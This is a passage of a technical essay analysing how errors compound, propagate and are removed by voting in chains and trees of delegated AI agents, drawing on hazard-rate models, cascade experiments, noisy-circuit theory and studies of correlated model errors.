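Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple model fits these results fairly well. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of human time is the same however far it has got. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the compounding argument with minutes as steps. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and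 that agents were poor at recovering.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, however good the agent is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply, and less often on long ones.

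Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A more flexible curve had fitted the data with a hazard rate that fell for every model, and fell even faster for humans. Recovery would produce a similar pattern, because success levels off with length when p is below 1.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent survives each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.5, and the two kinds are equally common. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. No task gets safer as it goes on, but the apparent chance of getting through the next hour rises from 70% to 76% to 81% because the longer tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones.

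Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against length can't separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, attempting a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as attempting a two-hour task of the same kind once. In the example above, both attempts succeed 53% of the time, which matches the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than a fresh first hour, so a single task as risky as the two attempts would be longer than two hours; if the hazard rose, it would be shorter.

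In the newer of METR's two data releases, the median for frontier models was about 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling one. For all five frontier models in the older release, comparisons between runs launched at different times favoured a rising hazard. The evidence in the newer release is weaker, because none of its ten frontier models gave a clear result on tasks that METR had timed people doing, rather than tasks with estimated times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could just mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

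So METR's data don't show that errors compound at a constant rate or that agents become less likely to err as they go along. To settle the question, someone would have to vary the length of the same task.

### When past errors cause new ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula as LeCun but point out its encouraging side, which is that a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. If each step is 99% accurate, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

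They then tested whether accuracy really stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

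To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories in which they set the share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled history with more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

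The experiment counts an answer as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The extra failures are therefore new errors rather than inherited ones. This means past errors raise ε, which is separate from p.

Self-conditioning has no effect on the chance of a flawless run in a chain without recovery, because the first error has already spoiled the run, but it matters when recovery is possible. If ε is 0.02 after a correct input but 0.2 after a wrong one, and p = 0.5, the risk for a document reader in the example rises from 3.8% to 4.4%. The increase is small because few nodes have a contaminated parent. A single agent on a long task is more exposed, since its errors stay in the context and can affect every later step. Handing a subtask to a new agent with a short brief may avoid some of this, though Sinha and colleagues tested only errors in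 a model's own history.

### Two experiments on chains of agents

*Hallucination Cascade* reports 500 runs across ten topics, half with two agents in a row and half with three. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on reference facts and a judging model's verdict. They scored factual accuracy separately.

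In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. The recursion can't produce this drop with a constant ε, because the risk starts below the limit at the root and can only rise. The first agent would have to err more often than the agents that revise its work, which is plausible because it has no draft to work from.

Factual accuracy should then have improved, but it fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Changes to individual claims help explain the drop. From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed the same and 7% got worse. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% were true claims that the next agent distorted or removed. A chain can evidently lose true statements while removing false ones, so modelling it requires at least one more rate, for the loss of correct content.

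Based on these figures, p is between about 0.2 and 0.5, depending on whether a softened or reworded error counts as passed on. It also wasn't constant, since the share of errors that survived unchanged fell from 25% at the first handoff to 18% at the second.

Some of the improvement may come from the models and not from the chain. The paper's averages for each model exactly match its averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and LLaMA always third. In a separate test of all six orders, the final score ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. GPT-5.3's score improved from 0.42 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last, so revising an existing answer does seem to help. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, which suggests that the drop in accuracy came more from changing models than from lengthening the chain.

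*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tracks errors planted in a chain that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures, an analyst computes ratios and growth rates, a writer writes them up, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the sources. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, typically shifting a dollar amount by 15–40%. A wrong cost figure could then lead to a wrong growth rate, and then to a sentence about supply problems.

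With no checks, 96.8% of the planted errors showed up in the researcher's output, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the reviewer's. The first figure is below 100% because of mismatched units. Dividing each figure by the one before gives a p of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.92 for the three handoffs. A constant p of 0.86 would give the same final figure but predict 83% after the analyst instead of 92%. Most of the loss happened at the writer, probably because a report of 300–500 words leaves out many of the numbers. The true values of p may be higher, since the count seems to include only the altered number itself and could miss a growth rate derived from it.

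The paper's best-known figures are miss rates for an automatic check that Singh and Pawar added at each handoff to compare numbers with reference values. The check missed 24.6% of the errors at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. These rates are 1 − c, where c is the catch rate, and don't measure how often one agent passes an error to the next.

The last published figure also looks inflated. The catches correspond to 261, 179 and 37 out of all 346 planted errors, but only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the third check. Of the errors still present at each stage, the three checks missed roughly 22%, 26% and 57%. Errors get harder to catch as they change form, but the increase is smaller than in the published figures.

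The checks weren't independent either. Three independent checks with the published rates would catch 89% of the errors, but the actual checks together caught 76.9%, only five errors more than the first check alone. With all three in place, 16.2% of the planted errors survived to the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, hardly better than no check, but it could only flag errors, not correct them, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether early checks are better than late ones.

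Neither experiment supports a single p for a whole chain. The recursion doesn't need one, because each level can have its own ε and p:

u(k+1) = ε(k+1) + (1 − ε(k+1))·p(k+1)·u(k).

Nodes at the same level of a tree of delegated work often do the same job, such as reading documents or comparing countries, so a developer could estimate one pair of rates for each level.

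## Spread from children to parent: when combining answers removes errors

In the drinking-water example, the user sees only the root's report, which depends on results from 81 document readers. When errors spread down the tree, the branching factor didn't affect any single node's risk, because each node has one parent. But a parent depends on results from b children, and whether extra children make its answer more or less reliable depends on how it combines those results.

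### When the parent needs every result

Suppose the report is right only if every figure in it is right. With ε = 0.02, the probability that all 81 readers are correct is 0.98^81, or 19%. The other 40 nodes can also make errors when they combine results, which lowers the chance of a correct report to 0.98^121, or 8.7%.

A node's result is right with probability (1 − ε)^S, where S is the size of its subtree. This gives 92% for a pollutant agent, 77% for a country agent and 45% for a continent agent. More children per node means more nodes that can fail, so for the report to be right half the time, ε must be about 0.6% in the 121-node tree but about 0.006% in the tree of 11,111 nodes with b = 10.

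A parent may also notice a wrong result, or not need it. Suppose each wrong result spoils the parent's own with probability p. For small risks, a parent's risk is then roughly

ε + bp × (the risk of one child),

so the reproduction number m = bp returns, this time as the factor by which risk grows from one level to the next. With b = 3 and ε = 0.02, the root is wrong 4.5% of the time for p = 0.2, 22% for p = 0.5 and 91% for p = 1. In the downward direction, a document reader at level 4 had a risk of only 3.8% at p = 0.5.

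Correlated errors among the children help here. If the 81 readers always failed together, all of them would be right in 98% of runs, compared with 19% if they failed independently.

### When the children answer the same question

Now suppose a parent gives three children the same document and the same yes-or-no question, and adopts the majority answer. If each child is right with probability r, independently of the others, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

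r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

If three children are each wrong 2% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.12% of the time. With five children, it is wrong 0.008% of the time. Adding children here removes errors, but only if each child is right more than half the time. Three children that are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right 35% of the time.

A tree can use both rules. If three readers vote on each of the 81 documents, the chance that all 81 answers are right rises from 19% to 91%, but this requires 162 more readers.

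Votes can also be nested, with parents voting on the outcomes of their children's votes. To follow accuracy through several levels, it helps to measure it from the level of a coin toss. Define the bias x as twice the accuracy minus one, so that x is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a node that is always right. Substituting r = (1 + x)/2 into the formula above gives the bias of a three-way majority:

(3x − x³)/2.

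When x is small, the cubic term hardly matters and the vote multiplies the bias by 1.5, the slope of the curve at zero. The slope is 1.875 for five children and 2.19 for seven.

One child's answer changes the result only when the other children are evenly split, so the slope is the number of children times the probability of an even split. When each child is right just over half the time, the other two of three children split about half the time, which gives a slope of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With five children, the other four split two against two with probability of about 3/8, which gives 5 × 3/8 = 1.875. An even split becomes less likely as b grows, so the slope grows only roughly as the square root of b. With 81 children it is 7.2, less than five times the slope for three.

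### Noisy messages and shared mistakes

A vote is weakened when a child's answer changes on the way to the parent, for instance when the parent reads a hedged "no" as a "yes". If this happens with probability f, an answer with bias x arrives with bias (1 − 2f)x. The factor 1 − 2f is the message fidelity, γ. A parent that counts correctly but reports the wrong outcome has the same effect one level higher, so γ can cover that mistake too.

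The children can also make the same mistake. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) model this in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. In each group of siblings, all give the same answer with probability ρ, in which case voting removes no errors. Otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two siblings' correctness is exactly ρ. The model therefore mixes the all-or-nothing pattern of downward spread with the independent one.

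Putting the two together for b = 3, children with bias x give their parent a bias of

ργx + (1 − ρ)(3γx − γ³x³)/2.

For small x, each level multiplies the bias by the gain:

gain = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ) × slope).

The formula holds for any odd b with the matching slope. A developer could estimate ρ by running several agents on the same tasks and correlating their successes and failures, and γ by giving agents known answers to pass on and counting how many arrive reversed.

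### The threshold for deep trees of votes

Liu and colleagues consider trees whose leaves are right more than 50% of the time. They prove that if the gain is 1 or less, the root's accuracy falls towards 50% as the tree gets deeper. If the gain is above 1, the root's accuracy settles at a fixed value above 50%, which is the same however accurate the leaves are. That value is 100% only if messages are perfect.

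The proof uses the ratio of a parent's bias to its children's bias. This ratio is close to the gain when the children are barely better than chance, and it shrinks as they improve because the vote has fewer errors to correct. If the gain is 1 or less, accuracy falls towards chance at every level. If the gain is above 1, weak answers get stronger from level to level. But when the children are nearly perfect, noise in the messages adds more errors than the vote removes, so the ratio is below 1. The ratio therefore equals 1 at exactly one bias in between, and the bias moves towards that value from either side.

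For b = 3 and ρ = 0, the gain is 1.5γ, so the threshold is γ = 2/3. This corresponds to a flip rate of 1/6. Above the threshold, setting the parent's bias equal to the children's and solving gives

x² = 2(gain − 1)/((1 − ρ)γ³).

The table shows this limit for four cases, along with the accuracy after four levels of voting, the depth of the running example.

| γ | ρ | Gain | Root, if leaves are 60% accurate | Root, if leaves are 98% accurate | Limit in a deep tree |
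|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 | 79% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 65% | 93% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.05 | 62% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 56% | 74% | 50% |

Four levels are too few for a sharp change at a gain of 1, as with the threshold for downward spread. The last two rows have gains on opposite sides of 1, and they differ by 6 percentage points for weak leaves and 12 for good ones.

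A gain above 1 also doesn't guarantee that voting is worthwhile. It means weak answers get stronger, but the tree can still be less accurate than a single leaf. If leaves are 98% accurate, this happens in every row except the first.

### Why use a tree at all, and at what cost

If one parent can read all the answers, nested votes are a poor choice. With 81 leaves that are 60% accurate and γ = 0.9, a single vote among all of them is right about 95% of the time, compared with 79% for four levels of three-way votes. Nested votes do worse because each one passes up only a yes or no, without how close the vote was. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a decision made with access to every leaf's answer can always be at least as good as one made from what a tree passes up. They use trees because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

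They also ask whether one stronger agent would be a better use of the budget. For weak leaves, they prove that a tree of votes multiplies the bias by at most the square root of the number of leaves. If doubling a single agent's budget multiplies its bias by more than √2, about 1.41, adding voters can't match it. If a single agent improves more slowly than this, the tree may do better, provided that the gain is high enough and the budget is large enough to cover message passing.

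### How far to trust the theorem

The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but nobody seems to have tested those assumptions on a working system. Liu and colleagues check the predicted boundary with a simulation that follows the same model, using b = 5, γ = 0.6 and leaves that are right 52.5% of the time, and varying ρ from 0 to 0.8. The simulated accuracies closely match the formula at depths of 10 and 30, and the change becomes sharper around the predicted threshold of ρ = 0.24. A full tree with b = 5 and depth 30 would have nearly 10^21 leaves. They also cite another team's comparisons of agent systems, but these match the model only qualitatively, and ρ and γ were not measured.

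The assumption about correlation is the most likely to mislead. The model draws independently for each group of siblings whether they share an answer, so other groups can still outvote one group's shared mistake. Oddly, this means that if messages are perfect, a deep enough tree becomes 100% accurate for any ρ below 1, even 0.99.

Real mistakes often depend on the question, and in a tree of votes every leaf answers the same question. Suppose each leaf is right 90% of the time on four questions in five, and 30% of the time on the fifth because its wording is misleading. A leaf's overall accuracy is then 78%, and the correlation between leaves is 0.34. If messages are passed up without error, one level of three-way votes raises accuracy to 82%, and a second level leaves it there. Repeated voting reduces accuracy on the misleading questions from 30% to almost zero, so with more levels overall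 accuracy falls towards 80%, instead of the 100% the theorem would predict.

A developer who measures ρ should also check how the errors are distributed, because the same ρ can come from two different patterns. Many groups of leaves may occasionally fail together, in which case other groups can outvote them. Or most of the leaves may get the same few questions wrong, in which case extra votes make a wrong answer to those questions more likely.

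### Older results on unreliable parts

The problem is much older than language models. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed in 1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if any of its parts might fail. He argued that designers should treat error as an essential part of the process, as important as the intended logic. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that reliable computation was possible because animal brains carry out long computations with noisy components.

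His construction used a part that takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts that it works if each part fails independently with a probability below 0.73%. The construction makes the circuit deeper because some of the parts only repair errors.

Researchers later studied how much noise any design could tolerate. In *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, Evans and Schulman (1999) calculated how fast a signal loses information as it passes through noisy parts, and derived two limits from the result. The first is that a reliable circuit built from noisy parts must be deeper than a noiseless one by at least a certain factor. The second is that no circuit built from k-input parts is reliable if the parts' failure rate exceeds 1/2 − 1/(2√k), which is 21% for three inputs.

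Exact limits on the flip rate are known for tree-shaped circuits, in which each part sends its output to exactly one other. Hajek and Weller showed that the limit for three inputs is 1/6, which is also the flip rate at which the gain of a three-way vote equals 1. Evans and Schulman then found the limit for every odd number of inputs. For five it is 23.3%, which again agrees with the majority formula. Unger proved that the limit is 8.9% for two inputs, where one input can't outvote the other.

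These limits apply to every kind of part with the given number of inputs, so a cleverer rule than majority voting wouldn't make a deep tree of three-way, yes-or-no decisions reliable if the flip rate is above 1/6. Richer messages might, because the proofs assume that each part sends a single yes or no. The proofs also assume that parts fail independently, which is much safer to assume for relays than for copies of a language model.

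### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The study counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

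Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company and, on the Hugging Face data, when they shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for these factors. Replacing every child with a better model may therefore make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Having both vote would be close to having only one of them vote.

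The error correlation ρ measures whether models fail on the same questions, while Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. The percentages therefore aren't values of ρ. On yes-or-no questions, two models that both fail always give the same wrong answer. With more options, they can give different wrong answers, which can change the result of a vote. If two children out of five are right and the other three each pick a different wrong answer, the right answer still gets the most votes.

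A third dataset comes closer to measuring ρ. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overestimates ρ, because each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating, so any mistake by the human looks like a mistake the models share.

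Liu and colleagues show that the mean squared error of an average can't fall below ρ times that of a single child, however many children there are. If ρ were really 0.65, averaging could remove at most 35% of that error. For yes-or-no votes with b = 3 and γ = 0.9, the gain at ρ = 0.65 would be 1.06, just above the threshold, and a deep tree would settle near 84%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had erred independently and been right only 30% of the time, the expected number of such questions would be about 0.02. On some of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong option, while on others their answers varied. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

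*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On questions where models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 independent models were each right only 63% of the time, their majority vote would be right 85% of the time.

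Part of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, which would lower the vote's accuracy even if errors were independent. The paper also stresses that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. On questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

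All five datasets compare different models. In a tree of agents, the children are often copies of one model, so they share its misunderstandings. But a model also makes slips that it wouldn't repeat if asked again, because its output is partly random. Voting among copies can remove these slips, but not the misunderstandings, because those lead most of the copies to vote for the same wrong answer.

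### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on a task where almost all errors were slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If the model got one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of making them all correctly without checks would be about 10^−456.

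Their system, MAKER, is a pipeline with a vote at every step. Each call gives the model the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers to the same step until one is three votes ahead of every other. The next step starts from the position in the winning answer.

If there is only one possible wrong answer, the odds that this rule picks the right one are (r/(1 − r))³. Swapping every vote in a sequence where the right answer wins by three gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins by three. The original sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones, and the swapped sequence has three more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (r/(1 − r))³ times as likely. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has such a partner, so the same ratio holds between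 the total chances of a right and a wrong result.

With r = 0.999, the odds are about a billion to one, and the chance of any error in the million steps is 0.1%. If the required lead were two votes, the odds would be a million to one and the run would succeed only about 35% of the time. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 999, so the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed voting among copies of an agent for the same purpose in trees of delegated questions.

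MAKER made no errors in the full run, but the result depends on three conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step had to be small enough that the right answer was more likely than any particular wrong one, because otherwise more votes would make a wrong result more likely. Answers also had to match exactly to be counted together, which is much harder to achieve with paragraphs than with disk moves.

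Errors also had to be nearly independent. As a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because with an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of double errors is about 10ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the two runs. Even a ρ of 0.2 would produce no double errors in about one in seven such tests.

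The full run is far stronger evidence. If all the votes on a step had been identical with probability ρ, as in Liu and colleagues' model, the run would have contained about 1,050ρ wrong moves. A perfect run would therefore have been unlikely unless ρ was below about 0.003, compared with 0.65 for résumé ratings.

The researchers had to filter responses to get this independence. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted ones often came from confused reasoning. MAKER discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, and sampled another. When the researchers counted long responses and repaired the formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two that independence would predict. Discarding the suspect responses removed only some of these double errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of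 voting, for no apparent reason. Because the pipeline needs every step to be correct, the run would have failed if the model usually gave the same wrong answer on even one step.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as support for its theory, in which a deep chain can stay reliable if agents cross-check each small step. It calls the match structural because the theory assumes checks are always sound, while a vote among random samples is only probably right. The theory also excludes debates between models, where a message can be persuasive and wrong.

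Most delegated work comes without a strategy, so someone has to decide how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which agents repeatedly split a problem in two, and other agents voted on the proposed splits and on how to recombine the results. They describe early results on multiplying large numbers as promising. For a task like the drinking-water report, two good plans would rarely be worded alike, so another model would have to judge which proposals count as the same vote, and that model can also make mistakes.

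## Wide or deep: arranging a fixed number of subtasks

The 81 document readers in the drinking-water example could report straight to the root (b = 81, d = 1) instead of through three levels of intermediate agents. They could also report to nine agents that each summarise nine reports for the root (b = 9, d = 2). In each case, the number of leaves is N = b^d = 81. Making the tree wider gives the root more to read but puts fewer summaries between it and the documents. For votes, one large count beat several nested ones. When parents summarise findings, the choice depends on how much an agent can read and how much it leaves out.

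### How many reports one agent can read

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Liu and colleagues point out that if the window holds W tokens and each report has t tokens, a parent can read at most W/t reports. With a window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 2,000, the limit is 100. The root could read all 81 reports in the example, but not 200, whatever the user's budget. Instructions and tool results also take up space, so the real limit is lower.

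In a tree, the limit applies to each node separately, so two levels with b = 100 can cover 10,000 leaves, and three can cover a million. The minimum depth is ln N / ln(W/t), rounded up, so the context window alone rarely requires more than two or three levels. Halving the report length doubles the maximum branching factor, but shorter reports leave more out.

### Why a single reader shouldn't do worse

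If everything fits in one context, a single reader can do at least as well as a tree, as Liu and colleagues show in a short proof. Everything the root of a tree reads comes from the leaves' reports, perhaps with some added randomness. A single reader with all the reports could write the same summaries, read only those, and give the same answer as the root, but it could also use the reports in other ways.

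Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach the same conclusion from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about what it describes. They hold the amount of reasoning fixed and assume "perfect context utilization", meaning an agent can use a fact in a long text as well as in a short one. In their tests on questions that combine several facts, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems at all but the smallest reasoning budget.

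Language models don't meet the first assumption. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's answers got much worse as prompts grew longer, and describes this as a general tendency of leading models even when the prompt fits in the context window. The inequality compares a summary with the full text, but a model may use only part of that text. Tran and Kiela accept that a multi-agent system can outperform a single agent when that part is small enough. *PACE* (2026) says splitting a task can also help when it needs separate contexts, tools that run in parallel, or isolated environments for running code.

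### What a long context costs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh the harm from a long context against the information lost when a fresh agent takes over. Suppose each item already in the context adds λ to the risk of the next step, and each handoff adds a risk of h. If each agent handles g items, the longer context adds about λg/2 per item on average, and the handoff adds h/g. The total is smallest when

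g = √(2h/λ).

This number doesn't depend on the length of the task, so a longer task needs more agents rather than more work per agent.

In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. A single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context held less than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000. The alternative was a chain of agents, each of which handled five transactions and left a note for the next. With 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right 64% of the time and the single agent 49%. With 100, the chain was right 10% of the time and the single agent was never right. Based on the measurements, the best group size was about 4.8 transactions per agent.

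The result may not carry over to other tasks. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with irrelevant text. At lengths up to 63,000 tokens, the same model's arithmetic didn't get measurably worse, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. A developer who cared only about correct arithmetic would have had no reason to split the work.

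Both tests used sequences of steps or single problems, but the same reasoning applies to separate branches of a tree. Anchan and Sen point out that one agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between branches, which would mean the gain comes from the fresh context rather than from using a second agent.

Splitting a task also causes more errors the more its pieces depend on each other. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes these errors from those due to length and those made in combining the results. If a German document sets a limit that applies only where a European directive doesn't set one, an agent that reads just one of the two can't report the rule correctly. The parent can correct this only if both reports mention the condition.

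### How much each extra level loses

A single-author preprint by He (September 2026) models how many of the N findings at the leaves reach the final answer. An agent that reads b items keeps each one with probability C·b^(−s), where C is the probability of keeping an item when it is the only one, and s sets how quickly that probability falls as b grows. With s = 0.34, doubling the number of items cuts each item's chance of being kept by 21%.

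In a tree of depth d, a finding has to survive d summaries, counting the root's answer as the last. The probability is

(C·b^(−s))^d = C^d · N^(−s),

because b^d = N. Each intermediate agent must also understand its brief, which happens with probability a. There are d − 1 briefs on the way down, since the leaves in this model are items such as search results and not agents. The expected number of findings delivered is therefore

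C^d · a^(d−1) · N^(1−s).

Splitting the work across more levels leaves the loss from crowding unchanged. Each agent reads fewer items, but each finding has to get through more summaries, and the two effects cancel exactly. Two levels with b = 10 lose as much to crowding as one level with b = 100. Every extra level also multiplies the number of findings by C·a, which is less than 1, so a flat tree delivers the most findings.

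The cancellation depends on the formula for crowding. If an agent could keep everything from up to eight items but lost a lot beyond that, extra levels with b = 8 would lose work only through misunderstood briefs, and a deep tree could deliver more than a flat one. He advises branching as widely as possible while keeping summaries nearly complete.

### Where the numbers come from

He estimated C from the logs of a research agent. After each of 16,082 searches, He checked whether the agent's next turn mentioned each result's address or distinctive words from its title. The agent mentioned the result in 57.1% of the 550 searches that returned only one, so C = 0.571. He acknowledges that the agent may have ignored some results because they were useless. A parent would probably keep more of a report that it had asked for.

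The crowding loss s was estimated from 600 research runs in which the agent came across 98,768 web addresses. The estimate is based on comparing addresses that arrived with similar numbers of chances left to use them. With 6 to 12 chances left, the agent used 11.5% of the addresses that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 others, and 3.0% of those that arrived when it held more than 250. Over all groups, s was 0.34. The fit is rough, because in the two groups with the most chances left, the share of addresses used rose again when the context held more than 250. The rough fit matters little for the choice of depth, since the factor N^(1−s) is the same for every tree.

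The third estimate, a = 0.939, comes from the same 1,012 annotated runs as the figure of one brief in sixteen going off target. The annotations record whether agents misunderstood each other at some point in a run, but not which brief failed, so he inferred the failure rate per brief from how the share of affected runs rose with the number of briefs. The true value of a may be higher, because a run that is going wrong tends to produce extra briefs and an agent that misunderstands its brief often still returns something useful.

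Together, these estimates give C·a = 0.536, so each extra level loses 46% of the findings that reach it. In the drinking-water example, a flat tree would deliver about ten of 81 findings and the 121-node tree fewer than two.

Later levels probably lose less than this. If an agent drops 43% of its items because they are irrelevant, the next agent has less reason to drop the rest. The model uses the same C at every level, although He concedes that a subagent's report is a different kind of object from a search result.

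### What depth protects

In He's model, the benefit of depth is that the root reads less. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, along with any errors in it, while the root's context lasts for the whole task. A flat root reads N items, but the root of a tree of depth d reads only N^(1/d) summaries. If each of these is wrong with probability ε, the chance that nothing wrong enters the root's context is

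(1 − ε)^(N^(1/d)).

The root could delete a wrong item, but *Context Has a Price* (2026) argues that this is expensive. Providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less for reusing it, but after a deletion the model has to process all the text that follows again. In the paper's example, a 1,000-token item is followed by 5,000 tokens of text, and stored tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones. Deleting the item costs the equivalent of 4,500 new tokens and saves the equivalent of 100 on each later request, so it takes 45 requests to break even.

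However, agents condense their contexts. In He's logs of coding agents, this happened 4,892 times, and the median context shrank to 15% of its previous length. The root's context is therefore less permanent than in the model.

The table combines both sides for N = 100 and ε = 0.02. The last column is the yield relative to a flat tree, multiplied by the chance that nothing wrong enters the root's context.

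| Depth | Items the root reads | Findings delivered | Relative yield | Chance nothing wrong enters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 1 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.54 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 91% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 94% | 0.14 |

### Why the best depth stays small

Each extra level loses 46% of the findings but protects the root less than the one before. A second level cuts the number of items the root reads from 100 to 10, while a third cuts it only from 10 to 4.6. With two levels, the chance that nothing wrong enters is 82%. More levels could raise it to 100% at most, a relative gain of 22%, which doesn't make up for losing 46% of the findings.

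In general, adding another level cannot help once this chance exceeds C·a. With ε = 0.02, that happens when the root reads 30 items or fewer. A flat tree is best for up to 36 leaves, two levels are best from there to about 1,900, and three are best up to about 120,000. Even for 10^16 leaves, He calculates a best depth of only nine.

The best depth doesn't change much with the error rate either. For N = 100, it is one if ε is 0.2%, two if ε is 2%, and three if ε is 20%.

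### How far the result depends on its assumptions

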